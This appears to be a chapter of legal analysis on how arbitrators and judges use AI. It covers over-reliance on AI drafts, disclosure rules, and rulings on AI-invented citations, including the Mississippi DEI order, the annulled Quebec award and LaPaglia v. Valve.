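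Reviewers' rate of agreement with an AI tool is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool is wrong. If the tool were right 99% of the time, careful reviewers would agree with it 99% of the time. A separate audit can measure the error rate. Suppose it finds serious errors in 5% of drafts, but reviewers make substantive changes to only 1%. Even if every change corrected a serious error, reviewers missed errors in at least 80% of the flawed drafts.

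Provisional notes provide a sharper test of whether a reviewer relied on the AI, because they record the reviewer's initial view. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can tell whether a person relied on the AI when its advice matches that view, so the informative cases are those where the two differ. An arbitrator who changes sides once after reading an AI draft may have found a better argument, but one who does so in 19 cases out of 20 has probably stopped exercising their own judgment. The most worrying cases are those where the reviewer gave up a correct view for the AI's wrong one.

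Most drafting systems record when a user opens and approves a document, which makes very short reviews easier to detect. Nobody can check 12 authorities and 40 findings in six minutes. A long review time does not show that the review was thorough, since a document can stay open for three hours while the reviewer does something else. Checking whether the reviewer also opened the cited cases and exhibits helps.

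A third sign of inadequate review is that the reviewer signs AI drafts unchanged. Comparing the AI's version with the signed one takes seconds. One unchanged draft may just have been good, but dozens in a row from the same reviewer suggest that the reviewer isn't checking them properly, particularly in disputes with conflicting evidence. The comparison should separate changes to findings, reasons and amounts from changes in style, because a reviewer can rewrite half the sentences without questioning any of the conclusions.

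Courts have to be careful with such records, since monitoring individual judges can threaten their independence. One option is to show the figures only to the judge concerned and publish totals for the whole court. Reviewers may also adapt to whatever the court measures, by leaving files open for longer or changing a few adjectives in every draft. A good result on planted errors is much harder to fake, because the reviewer has to find them.

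## Telling the parties about AI use and letting them respond

Calder cannot point out that an AI summary left out its second defence unless the arbitrator shows Calder the summary. Many AI rules call for "transparency", which covers three different duties: disclosing that someone used AI, disclosing how they used it, and inviting the parties to comment on what it produced. An arbitrator can fulfil one of these duties and still breach another.

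### What each duty requires

Disclosing that a party used AI usually adds little to fairness. If Norwood's lawyers draft their claim with an LLM, Calder still receives the claim and can answer it. Disclosure matters more to due process when AI has changed the evidence, for example by translating a witness statement or cleaning up a recording, because Calder might otherwise mistake the result for the original.

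Whether AI was used at all matters more when the user is the arbitrator. The parties are entitled to the arbitrator's own decision, and they cannot object to improper delegation they do not know about. They also have an interest in where their documents go. If an arbitrator uploads Calder's technical drawings to a public chatbot and tells the parties only afterwards, it is too late to keep the drawings confidential.

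A party that offers AI output as evidence should disclose the tool, the task, the prompt and the material supplied, because the other side can hardly test a result without knowing what produced it. CIArb's *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) suggests that arbitrators check whether the source data is in the record and ask the parties to explain its link to the output if that is unclear. Decision-makers can disclose much less about their own use of AI, since they deliberate in private. They should disclose more when the output works like evidence, such as a risk score or a damages calculation, because the parties need to be able to challenge it.

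Parties seldom need to do anything extra to invite comment, because they already send each other what they file. For a decision-maker, inviting comment is the strictest of these duties. If AI output introduces facts or law that could affect the result and that the parties have not addressed, the decision-maker must give them a chance to respond, just as if the material had come from a textbook.

An arbitrator who discloses at the start that they may use AI for research still breaches the losing party's right to be heard if they base the award on a case neither side has seen. An arbitrator who never mentions AI but sends the case to both sides and considers their replies respects that right, though the parties may still have a complaint about delegation or confidentiality.

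### Disclosure rules for arbitrators and courts

Arbitration guidance differs in which uses of AI it covers and how strict its disclosure provisions are. The law firm Freshfields compares the main texts in *Principles Guiding the Use of AI in Arbitral Proceedings (Part II)* (2026), and Aceris Law's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence for Its View on Legal Issues?* (2026) describes a further rule for US labour arbitrators. AAA-ICDR refers to the American Arbitration Association and its international division.

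| Guidance | Arbitrators' AI use that it covers | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| CIArb (2025) | Any AI tool | Encouraged to consult the parties first; should refrain if the parties disagree |
| SCC (2024) | Any use in research, in interpreting facts or law, or in applying the law | Encouraged to disclose |
| AAA-ICDR (2025) | Generative AI that could materially affect the process or the reasoning | Advised to disclose at the outset |
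| SVAMC (2024) | AI-generated information from outside the record | Should disclose before relying on it and, where practicable, let the parties comment |
| VIAC (2025) | Any AI tool | May disclose, at their discretion |
| National Academy of Arbitrators (2026), US labour disputes | Research, summaries of evidence, drafting the award | Must disclose; need both parties' consent if AI assists in deciding |

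Freshfields calls the AAA-ICDR rule mandatory, but AAA-ICDR's *2025 Future Dispute Resolution Conference Report* presents it as advice.

These differences matter even for a common task such as summarising the file in the oven dispute. The labour arbitrators' rule would require disclosure, and CIArb would have the arbitrator consult the parties first. Under the SVAMC text the arbitrator could stay silent, because that text covers only material from outside the record and the summary adds none. But a summary that omits Calder's second defence could change the result as much as an outside case could.

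CIArb's documents give the parties different amounts of control. The guideline in effect gives each party a veto over the arbitrator's tools. The longer of the two model procedural orders lets the parties comment on a high-risk use but leaves the decision to the tribunal. The model agreement lets arbitrators use any tool they deem appropriate if they disclose it in advance. Under that agreement, the guideline prevails in a conflict, but the guideline makes the veto subject to whatever the parties have agreed. It is therefore unclear whether a party that signs the agreement keeps its veto.

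Most of these texts require less disclosure from the parties. The SCC and AAA-ICDR texts don't mention disclosure by parties, and the SVAMC text suggests deciding case by case whether it is needed. Under CIArb's guideline, a tribunal may require disclosure where AI use could affect the evidence or the outcome, but not for private uses that don't affect the proceedings.

Courts, by contrast, have mostly regulated the people who appear before them. The Illinois Supreme Court does not require disclosure of AI use in pleadings. One magistrate judge in northern California does, and may exclude AI-generated evidence that a party failed to identify. According to Freshfields, the judge's order also requires lead counsel to verify AI-assisted content personally and keep records of the prompts. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that filers in Connecticut's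 state courts must check all AI-generated citations and evidence or risk sanctions that could end their case.

English judges generally do not have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, and their AI guidance keeps that rule. Judge McNall still disclosed his AI summaries in the tax decision. The parties therefore learned about them in time to appeal, but too late to correct a summary. The case for earlier notice is stronger in arbitration, because the parties usually cannot appeal.

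### The arguments over disclosure

Early disclosure lets a party object while the arbitrator can still change course. Calder could say that it does not want its drawings in a particular tool, or ask to see the summary before the arbitrator relies on it. After the award, Calder could only go to court on narrow grounds. (Disclosure also helps the arbitrator, since a party that knows and stays silent may lose the right to object, as the next section explains.)

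Knowing how someone used AI also lets the other side test the result. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes an engineer who gave expert evidence for the manufacturer 3M after a fatal explosion in Houston. During his deposition he handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, including a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault" that his report alone would not have revealed. The jury assigned 3M 30% of the fault, though nobody can tell how much the history contributed.

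In a Connecticut case against Shell, a magistrate judge ordered the plaintiff to produce its expert's prompts. The expert had used a ChatGPT-based program to narrow down the defendants' documents, and the judge considered that selection part of the expert's methodology. The order is on hold while the district judge considers an objection. If it stands, its reasoning would be relevant to other cases in which AI selects the evidence an expert reads.

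The most serious objection to disclosing a decision-maker's prompts is that it would compromise the secrecy of deliberations. An arbitrator who asks an AI tool for the best argument against a tentative view reveals that view in the prompt. If the parties could read the prompt, the arbitrator might stop testing ideas, which would make the award worse. This is a reason to keep prompts confidential, but the arbitrator can still disclose the tool and the task without revealing a tentative view.

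Parties have a similar concern about their own prompts, and US courts have not settled how far privilege protects those prompts. Freshfields contrasts two 2026 rulings. A New York federal court refused to protect exchanges with a public AI tool, partly because they were not confidential. A Michigan federal court protected the AI chats of a woman representing herself because they reflected her own analysis of the case.

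Another objection is that AI is now part of ordinary software, including search engines and word processors, so a duty to disclose every use would produce uninformative boilerplate. According to Freshfields' *AI-generated procedural challenges in international arbitration*, parties will probably say that their internal use of AI is no different from using a search engine, and it is unsettled when AI use becomes material.

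Leaving that judgment to the user also fails when an arbitrator does not notice that a summary has influenced them, because they will sincerely report that it had no material effect. A list of tasks that require disclosure avoids much of this problem. The arbitrator would have to disclose any tool that selects or summarises evidence, supplies law or facts, assesses the merits or drafts reasons, but not a spelling checker.

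Disclosure can also start arguments that aren't worth the time or expense. Under CIArb's longer model order, the parties have 14 days to comment on a tribunal's proposed high-risk use of AI and can ask for a hearing, after which the tribunal has another 14 days to decide. That could delay a small case by more than a month. In a patent case, Apple argued that an expert had used AI because her corrected report contained more em dashes, and the court called this evidence "unimpressive". Arbitrators can avoid most such disputes by settling a short list of permitted uses at the first case conference and reserving the longer procedure for other uses.

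Disclosing AI use may invite challenges that people avoid by not disclosing it. Some AI companies are adding watermarks, which are statistical patterns that help software estimate whether a particular model wrote a text. Watermarks may expose some undisclosed drafting, but they won't reveal that someone used AI to choose which exhibits to read.

On balance, arbitrators should tell the parties which AI tool they will use, and for what task, before they use it on the evidence or the merits. If the parties can comment on any new material, they lose little when the prompts stay private.

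### A legal point that neither party argued

Suppose English law governs the oven contract. The arbitrator asks an LLM whether the late-delivery clause raises any problems, and it suggests that the clause may be a penalty. English courts refuse to enforce a clause that makes a party pay a sum out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in performance. Calder's lawyers never raised this point. If the arbitrator accepts it, Norwood could lose its £300,000.

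Lawyers call arbitrators' freedom to do their own legal research *iura novit arbiter* ("the arbitrator knows the law"). Aceris Law compares asking AI to find authorities on a known issue to ordinary research, and accepts that an arbitrator may ask AI for arguments against a tentative view.

The parties have already argued about whether an informal message can change the contract. If the LLM finds another decision supporting a rule that both sides have discussed, the arbitrator can normally read it and cite it without asking them for further argument. The arbitrator needs to notify them if the new decision changes the rule or supplies a step in the argument that neither side has addressed.

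The penalty point is new, and that matters because Norwood would have prepared its case differently if it had known. It might have called the director who negotiated the clause, or shown that a late start would put a supermarket contract at risk. A useful test is therefore whether a party could reasonably have offered different arguments or evidence if it had known of the point. If it could, and the point may affect the result, the arbitrator has to raise it before relying on it.

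Facts need even more care. If the LLM adds that bakery floors usually take ten weeks to finish, the arbitrator has received evidence from a source that neither side can question. Checking the figure on a website would not solve the problem, because the website is not in the record either. The arbitrator should ignore the figure or let the parties respond with evidence about the actual floor.

A short notice to both companies would cure the problem:

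> The tribunal is considering whether the late-delivery clause is unenforceable as a penalty. Neither party has addressed this, and the tribunal has formed no view. The attached decision sets out the test. Each party may file submissions and evidence within 14 days and reply within a further seven.

The notice includes a copy of the decision because an LLM's description of it could be wrong. It invites evidence as well as argument, since the answer depends on Norwood's commercial interests. The parties can answer the point without being told that AI was used, although a separate disclosure rule may require disclosing it. The arbitrator also has to read the replies with an open mind. A notice sent after the award is written would give the parties little more than a formal chance to be heard.

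If the arbitrator raises the point, Calder gains a defence that its own lawyers missed, and Norwood may suspect bias. Unless the law requires the tribunal to consider the point, the arbitrator can often leave it out and decide the case on the arguments the parties chose. Arbitrators will face this choice more often now that an LLM can suggest ten unargued points in a minute.

### A score that the defendant could not inspect

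*State v. Loomis*, decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in 2016, concerned a defendant who knew that the court had used a tool but could not find out how it worked. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

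Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of the scores, because the company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret. The court rejected his due process claim. It reasoned that he had received the same report as the judge, could check his answers and criminal history, and could argue that the scores were wrong. The sentencing judge had also given other reasons for the sentence.

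The court did limit future use. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the decisive factor. Reports that contain them must warn judges, among other things, that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher-risk.

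Checking the inputs is less useful than the court implied. Law professor Rebecca Wexler has described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was refused parole after a high COMPAS score. He found a mistake in one of the answers, but could not show that it had changed the score because he did not know how much that answer counted. It also does not help a defendant that the judge knows equally little. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* expressed doubt that the warnings would make judges more sceptical, since judges would still not know how much less weight to give a score.

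The ruling can reasonably be defended, since sentencing judges consider many imperfect sources and a formula alone would mean little to most defendants. Evidence of how often people with the same score reoffended in Wisconsin would have been more useful, and the company could have supplied it without revealing the formula. But the court did not require such evidence before judges used the tool, and one of its warnings was that nobody had yet completed a validation study for the state's population.

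The same reasoning applies to LLMs. Their calculations involve billions of numbers that no party could read as a formula, so a party gains more from being able to run its own tests, such as swapping the order of the arguments. Trade secrets need not prevent this. According to Freshfields, the AI rules of JAMS, a US arbitration provider, let experts inspect an AI system in a secure environment but not take any materials away.

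### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

In US federal courts, Rule 702 sets a reliability test for expert testimony, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert. For example, a company could have an office manager type its sales figures into a program and present the program's estimate of its losses. The manager could not explain the method, and nobody can cross-examine the program. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test to such evidence.

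Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force, and the committee drafting it may never adopt it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a first version in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and to study a revised draft, according to its chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Experts discussed the proposal at the committee's meeting in Boston on 15 October and struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Any version would need another round of public comment. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start date more than three years away.

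The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as strong validation tests. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges would consider whether the opponent can access the system and whether anyone can reproduce the output, which are questions Loomis could not get answered.

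Critics say the rule could make routine evidence, such as location data, harder to use. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* also reports a concern that the cost of experts would favour richer parties. That is a problem for equality of arms, but without an expert requirement the poorer party might face an AI conclusion it cannot afford to rebut. Others feared the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

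Even if adopted, Rule 707 would leave large gaps. It covers evidence that a party offers at trial, so it would not apply to a judge who privately asks an LLM for a summary. It would not have helped Loomis, because he was sentenced in a state court and the federal evidence rules generally do not apply at sentencing. Ontario may act sooner. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent the province's Attorney General a proposal to make parties disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts behind AI-generated evidence, according to The Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

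### A model record of AI use

A decision-maker who keeps a record while using AI can answer later questions about it without relying on memory. The SVAMC guidelines suggest disclosing, where appropriate, the tool's name, version and settings, a short description of how it was used, and the complete prompt and output. A useful record also notes what the user verified, because the prompt and output don't show whether anyone checked the output.

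The record doesn't have to be fully open to the parties. In the oven dispute, the arbitrator could share the basic facts and keep the prompts and output sealed, which would protect the deliberations but preserve the material in case a court needs it. Both sides should agree to this arrangement at the start, including how long the arbitrator keeps the files. One page is enough for each substantial use:

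| Entry | Example from the oven dispute |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Product name, underlying model and version, settings, date of use; private account whose provider does not train on the files |
| Task | Summarise each side's claims and defences, with page references; full prompt saved |
| Material supplied | Both sides' submissions and all filed exhibits; none of the arbitrator's notes |
| Output kept | Nine-page summary, saved before any editing |
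| Checks made | Opened every cited page; compared the summary with both sides' submissions; added Calder's second defence, which it had omitted; found no new law or facts that required notice |
| Who may see it | Both parties: tool, task, material supplied and checks. Prompt and output: sealed unless a court orders access |

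## Challenging a judgment or award shaped by AI

In most legal systems, the losing party can overturn a judgment or award only by showing a fault that the law already recognises, such as a mistake of law or an unfair procedure. The use of AI is not in itself such a fault, and is relevant mainly as an explanation of how one came about.

The loser can appeal against most court judgments. After an arbitration, the loser can ask a court at the seat, the arbitration's legal home, to set the award aside. The loser can also wait until the winner tries to enforce the award, often in another country, and ask the court there to refuse.

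### What the losing party has to show

A challenge to an award normally has to clear these hurdles, roughly in this order:

1. The party applies in time and to the right court.
2. It identifies a fault on the statute's list of grounds.
3. It proves that the fault probably happened.
4. It shows that the fault was serious and, in many systems, that it could have changed the result.
5. It shows that it did not know of the fault earlier and keep quiet.

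A party has little time to discover how an arbitrator wrote an award before the deadline to challenge it. England allows 28 days, and the losing party must first use any available procedure for asking the arbitrator to correct or complete the award. Quebec allows three months.

An appeal is easier, because the appeal court can apply the real law without asking who or what invented a case. But if the real law leads to the same result, the court may leave a bad judgment in place.

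### The Mississippi restraining order

In *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a US appeals court dealt with material invented by AI in a judge's own orders. In April 2025, Mississippi banned diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities, along with teaching on a list of "divisive concepts". Teachers, students, parents and organisations argued that the ban was unconstitutional. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which briefly stopped the state from enforcing parts of the law.

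*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists the errors the appeals court found in the order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties and two officials whom nobody had sued in those roles. It cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. It quoted four phrases, including "critical race theory", that are not in the statute. It also stated, without evidence, that three universities or colleges had already cancelled programmes because of the law. Some of the 11 wrongly named plaintiffs were real organisations, such as the Mississippi Library Association, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026).

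The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate then replaced the order on the public docket with a corrected version, which he filed on 23 July but dated 20 July. The state asked him to restore the original and explain the errors, partly because, as News From The States reports, the appeals court would need a complete record. He refused on 1 August and attributed the problems to "clerical errors", according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*. The original survived in the file because the state had attached a copy to one of its motions, and the appeals judges later called themselves "lucky" to have it.

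The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a 1974 appeals decision that does not exist. Journalists at Mississippi Today noticed this within days, as the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025). In August, weeks after the journalists had questioned the case, Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting block on the law, and incorporated the corrected order by reference, which made the invented case part of a second ruling.

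Wingate explained himself only after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him. In a letter of 21 October 2025, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information on the docket, and that the court had posted an early draft before it had been through his chambers' usual checks. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information rather than a flaw in the core legal reasoning.

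This explanation fits the first order better than the second. Wingate presented the corrected version as the proper one, yet it contained *Cousins*, which he does not mention in his letter. He also told Grassley that a second clerk would now review every draft and that staff would print each cited case from a legal database, a step that would have exposed *Cousins* immediately.

The state appealed the injunction to the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals. Before the hearing, the judges told both sides to be ready to discuss moving the case to another judge because of the AI use, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* (2026). Brewer (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* that one judge asked at the hearing whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision.

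On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the case to a different judge. Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" in the opening of the opinion, which Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) reprints.

One of the panel's two complaints was that Wingate had got the law wrong by misreading precedent and accepting the plaintiffs' claims with hardly any analysis of his own. That would probably have been enough to overturn the injunction even if nobody had used AI.

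The inventions mattered more for the decision to replace the judge, which US appeals courts rarely do. National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) reproduces the panel's reasoning. Wingate had deleted the false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them, which suggested that he would struggle to give up his first view. He might also be tempted to prove himself right after the embarrassment. Returning the case to him would lower public respect for the courts, and the benefit of a new judge outweighed the burden of repeated work. Under its second test, the panel found that an objective observer might question whether the proceedings were impartial, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

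This reasoning helps future challengers because it does not require proof of what the AI contributed to the decision. The panel based its conclusions on how the judge behaved once he knew about the errors. A judge who had published both versions, withdrawn the order and reconsidered the evidence would have been much harder to remove. The panel's third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the opinion's final paragraph, so all three agreed on the outcome but only two endorsed the harsh criticism.

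Much of the harm fell on the teachers and students, who had not written the order or opposed the state's request to correct it. They lost the injunction, and the law could take effect seven days after their time to seek a rehearing ran out or the court refused one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026). The panel did not decide whether the ban was constitutional, so a new judge has to take up that question more than a year after the case began.

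### An order written by one side's lawyer

In some American courts, a judge asks the winning side's lawyer to draft the order and then signs it. An invented case entered a Georgia ruling this way. Three former employees had sued Henry County Schools for race discrimination. The trial judge refused to dismiss their lawsuits and signed an order that the plaintiffs' lawyer had written.

On 10 June 2026, the Georgia Court of Appeals found several legal errors in the order, including at least one case that it attributed to generative AI, according to CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations*. It reversed parts of the ruling, vacated the part on federal discrimination claims and told the trial court to reconsider those claims under the correct legal standard. The appeals judges called it "troubling" that the lawyer submitted the order and "regrettable" that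 the trial court didn't notice the errors.

The school district did not have to prove that the judge had used AI, because an appeal corrects legal errors whatever their source. Nothing suggests that the judge did use it. The case also shows that a court can ban AI in its own chambers and still issue reasons written by AI. The usual checks are weaker when a lawyer supplies the draft, because the lawyer's client benefits from it.

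### The annulled award in Quebec

The leading arbitration case is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Centre de Santé Osman, a care home in Montreal, agreed in August 2019 to provide places for a public health authority. By the claimants' count, its first resident arrived 23 months later. Osman sought about C$1,225,000 for the time it had kept places available without payment.

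Its contract required written notice of any dispute within 90 days. The health authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, but Osman's trade association, ARIHQ, did not send the notice until August 2024. The sole arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard half a day of argument and, on 8 August 2025, dismissed the claim as too late. ARIHQ and Osman applied to annul the award on 5 and 6 November, just inside the three-month limit.

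They first argued that the 90-day clause was contrary to public policy, because Quebec law forbids contracts from changing the legal time limits for lawsuits. Judge Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because a court reviews whether an award's result, not its reasoning, is contrary to public policy. Even a mistake about a mandatory law does not justify annulment, and an award can be "surprising, or even legally tenuous" and still stand.

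The successful argument was that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. The health authority objected that AI use is not on the statutory list of grounds. Sheehan accepted this, but said that the parties had agreed to have a jointly chosen arbitrator decide the dispute, and that a serious departure from that agreement is on the list.

The evidence came from the award's footnotes. Jeanniot relied on a legal scholar's article that nobody could find, three court decisions and one earlier arbitral award. The reference numbers of the three decisions led to unrelated cases. Quebec's legal information service, SOQUIJ, confirmed that the arbitral award did not exist. A tribunal decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day limit set by labour law rather than by a contract. The arbitrator cited only these five authorities in his own analysis. The award's other citations appeared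 where he summarised the parties' arguments.

The health authority argued that the court needed an expert to find that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan disagreed, because a party in a civil case only has to prove that something is more likely than not, and anyone could look up the references. Since every authority cited was fictitious, he concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up reviewing the outcome.

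That last step is open to question. According to Mayer Brown, Jeanniot told Global Arbitration Review that he had decided the case and written the award himself. He had then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning", and had not checked them. An arbitrator who let the AI decide would leave the same fake footnotes, so although they prove that nobody read the sources, they cannot show whether the arbitrator reached the conclusion before or after using the AI.

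The annulment is defensible even if Jeanniot's account is accepted. Sheehan stressed that writing reasons is part of deciding, because people often discover that a first impression is wrong only when they try to justify it. If Jeanniot reached his conclusion first and never read an authority on it, he skipped that test. But this is a failure to verify rather than a delegation of the decision, and a court that accepted his account might have needed a different legal label.

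The effect on the result was also less obvious than in a case where the real law contradicted the award. Sheehan cited a real appeal decision enforcing a contract's 120-day notice requirement, so a competent arbitrator could have reached the same conclusion. But another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently, so the question was open. Sheehan held that a party could reasonably believe that reading real decisions would have made the arbitrator reconsider, and that the breach had probably had a significant impact.

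He limited the ruling, saying that not every award with wrong references or AI-assisted drafting should be set aside. The outcome may differ where the AI use was minimal or concerned a less important issue. A court has to weigh the type of breach, the harm to the integrity of the proceedings and the effect on the award. He also noted that an appeal court, applying a different test, might uphold a correct decision despite a similar breach.

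The parties had 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. Osman had won no money, and the health authority could raise the 90-day deadline again.

### A challenge that relied on suspicion

The award in *LaPaglia v. Valve* contains nothing as easy to check as a false citation. John LaPaglia, who buys computer games, claimed that Valve had used the dominance of its online store, Steam, to inflate prices. The arbitrator heard 23 consumers' claims together over ten days in December 2024, which produced a 2,000-page transcript. He ruled for Valve in a 29-page award on 7 January 2025, 15 days after the final written arguments.

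In his court filing, LaPaglia (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, claimed that the arbitrator had handed his role to AI. He offered several pieces of indirect evidence:

- The arbitrator had told the parties that he once used ChatGPT to write an article about his aviation club.
- He had said that he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos, and he issued the award on the day he was due to leave.
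- The award contained statements that neither side had presented, including one about horror elements in the children's game Roblox and one about a partnership between Sony and Microsoft.
- ChatGPT, when a law clerk asked it about the Roblox paragraph, answered that the awkward and repetitive wording suggested AI.

Valve responded that LaPaglia had no evidence that the arbitrator had used AI for the award. Valve also argued, as Reynolds recounts in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, that people write odd sentences and get facts wrong too, and that neither fault meets the federal standard for vacating an award. It added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's own arbitration lawyers for filing fake citations generated by AI.

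In December 2025, Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition without deciding the question, because the dispute did not meet the federal requirement that a case between citizens of different states involve more than $75,000, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed*. The ruling therefore sets no precedent on AI-written awards.

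LaPaglia's best evidence did not depend on whether the arbitrator used AI. If the award relied on facts from outside the record, he had lost the chance to answer them, whether they came from ChatGPT, a magazine or the arbitrator's own memory. He also said that the award never addressed his separate claim about a defective game, although he had testified about it and Valve had cross-examined him. A court could check either complaint by comparing the award with the transcript, but his argument that a machine had replaced the arbitrator was much harder to prove.

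### Why AI-text detectors are poor evidence

When someone asks ChatGPT whether AI wrote a paragraph, it produces a plausible answer from the wording alone, because it has no general record of what it has written for other people. Purpose-built detectors at least measure statistical patterns, such as how predictable each word is. But legal writing is full of predictable phrases, and an arbitrator who edits an AI draft removes some of the patterns.

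Even a fairly good detector of AI-written text can leave a court undecided. Suppose AI wrote the reasons in one award in ten, and a detector flags 90% of those awards and 10% of the awards that people wrote. Of 1,000 awards, it flags 90 of the 100 written by AI and 90 of the 900 written by people. A flagged award is equally likely to have been written by AI or by a person, so the flag alone does not meet the civil standard of proof.

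Invented citations are much stronger evidence, because people rarely produce them. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, told the ABA Journal in *Who or what is to blame* that she had never heard of a judge or clerk making up a case name. Suppose one in 100 AI-written awards contains a group of fictitious cases, and one in 10,000 human-written awards does. With the same starting assumption, an award that contains such a group has about a 92% chance of being AI-written. These figures are also hypothetical, but they show why a feature's rarity in human writing matters more than how suspicious a passage sounds.

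An AI-text detector also can't show whether an arbitrator delegated the decision, because it assesses only the wording. If an arbitrator dictates every finding and asks an LLM to improve the English, the text will look AI-written even though the arbitrator made the decision. An arbitrator who accepts an LLM's recommendation and explains it in their own words has delegated the decision, but the text will look human.

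Judges can also be too quick to suspect AI. *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI* (Zeller, 2026) reports that a Fifth Circuit judge hinted in a published opinion that Judge Rodriguez had misused AI to decide an election case. Rodriguez had tested an AI tool on a voting-rights record, but the article the Fifth Circuit judge cited did not support her claim.

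Some of the strongest evidence comes from judges' own admissions. Wingate made one in reply to a senator's letter, and Dechert reports that an Oklahoma judge told a state investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and cited two non-existent cases in an order. Private arbitrators face much less of this outside scrutiny.

### The grounds for attacking an award

The main statutes predate the use of LLMs to draft awards, so a challenger has to base a complaint about AI on one of their existing grounds.

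| Law | Grounds that could cover AI use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Arbitration Act, section 10 | The arbitrator refused to hear important evidence, otherwise misbehaved to a party's prejudice, or exceeded their powers | An ordinary mistake of law or fact is not enough |
| English Arbitration Act 1996, sections 33 and 68 | The tribunal acted unfairly or failed to deal with an issue that a party raised | The irregularity must have caused substantial injustice; section 73 bars late objections |
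| French Code of Civil Procedure, article 1520 | The tribunal did not keep to its mandate, a party could not debate material that decided the case, or the award conflicts with international public policy | The court does not rehear the merits |
| New York Convention, article V | A party could not present its case, the procedure departed from the agreement, or the award conflicts with the enforcing country's public policy | The court only refuses enforcement in its own country |

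In the United States, a party challenging an award over AI-written reasons would probably argue, as LaPaglia did, that the arbitrator exceeded their powers by passing to software a job the parties had agreed to give to a person. LaPaglia compared this with older cases in which courts annulled awards because someone other than the appointed arbitrator had decided part of the dispute.

English law offers a more direct way to challenge an award based on material that the parties never saw. Section 33 requires the tribunal to give each party a reasonable opportunity to put its case and answer the other side's. Mayer Brown cites *P v D* (2019), in which the High Court set aside an award because it rested on a finding that nobody had put to the relevant witness. An invented precedent that first appears in the award raises a similar problem. The challenger must also show substantial injustice, meaning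 that the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity.

Under section 73, a party that continues with the arbitration without objecting loses even a well-founded complaint unless it could not have discovered the problem with reasonable diligence. If Norwood's lawyers cite a fake case and Calder's lawyers never look it up, Calder may be unable to complain later, because a search of a few minutes could have exposed it. This difficulty does not arise when the arbitrator adds the fake case to the final award without warning, because there is no hearing left at which to object.

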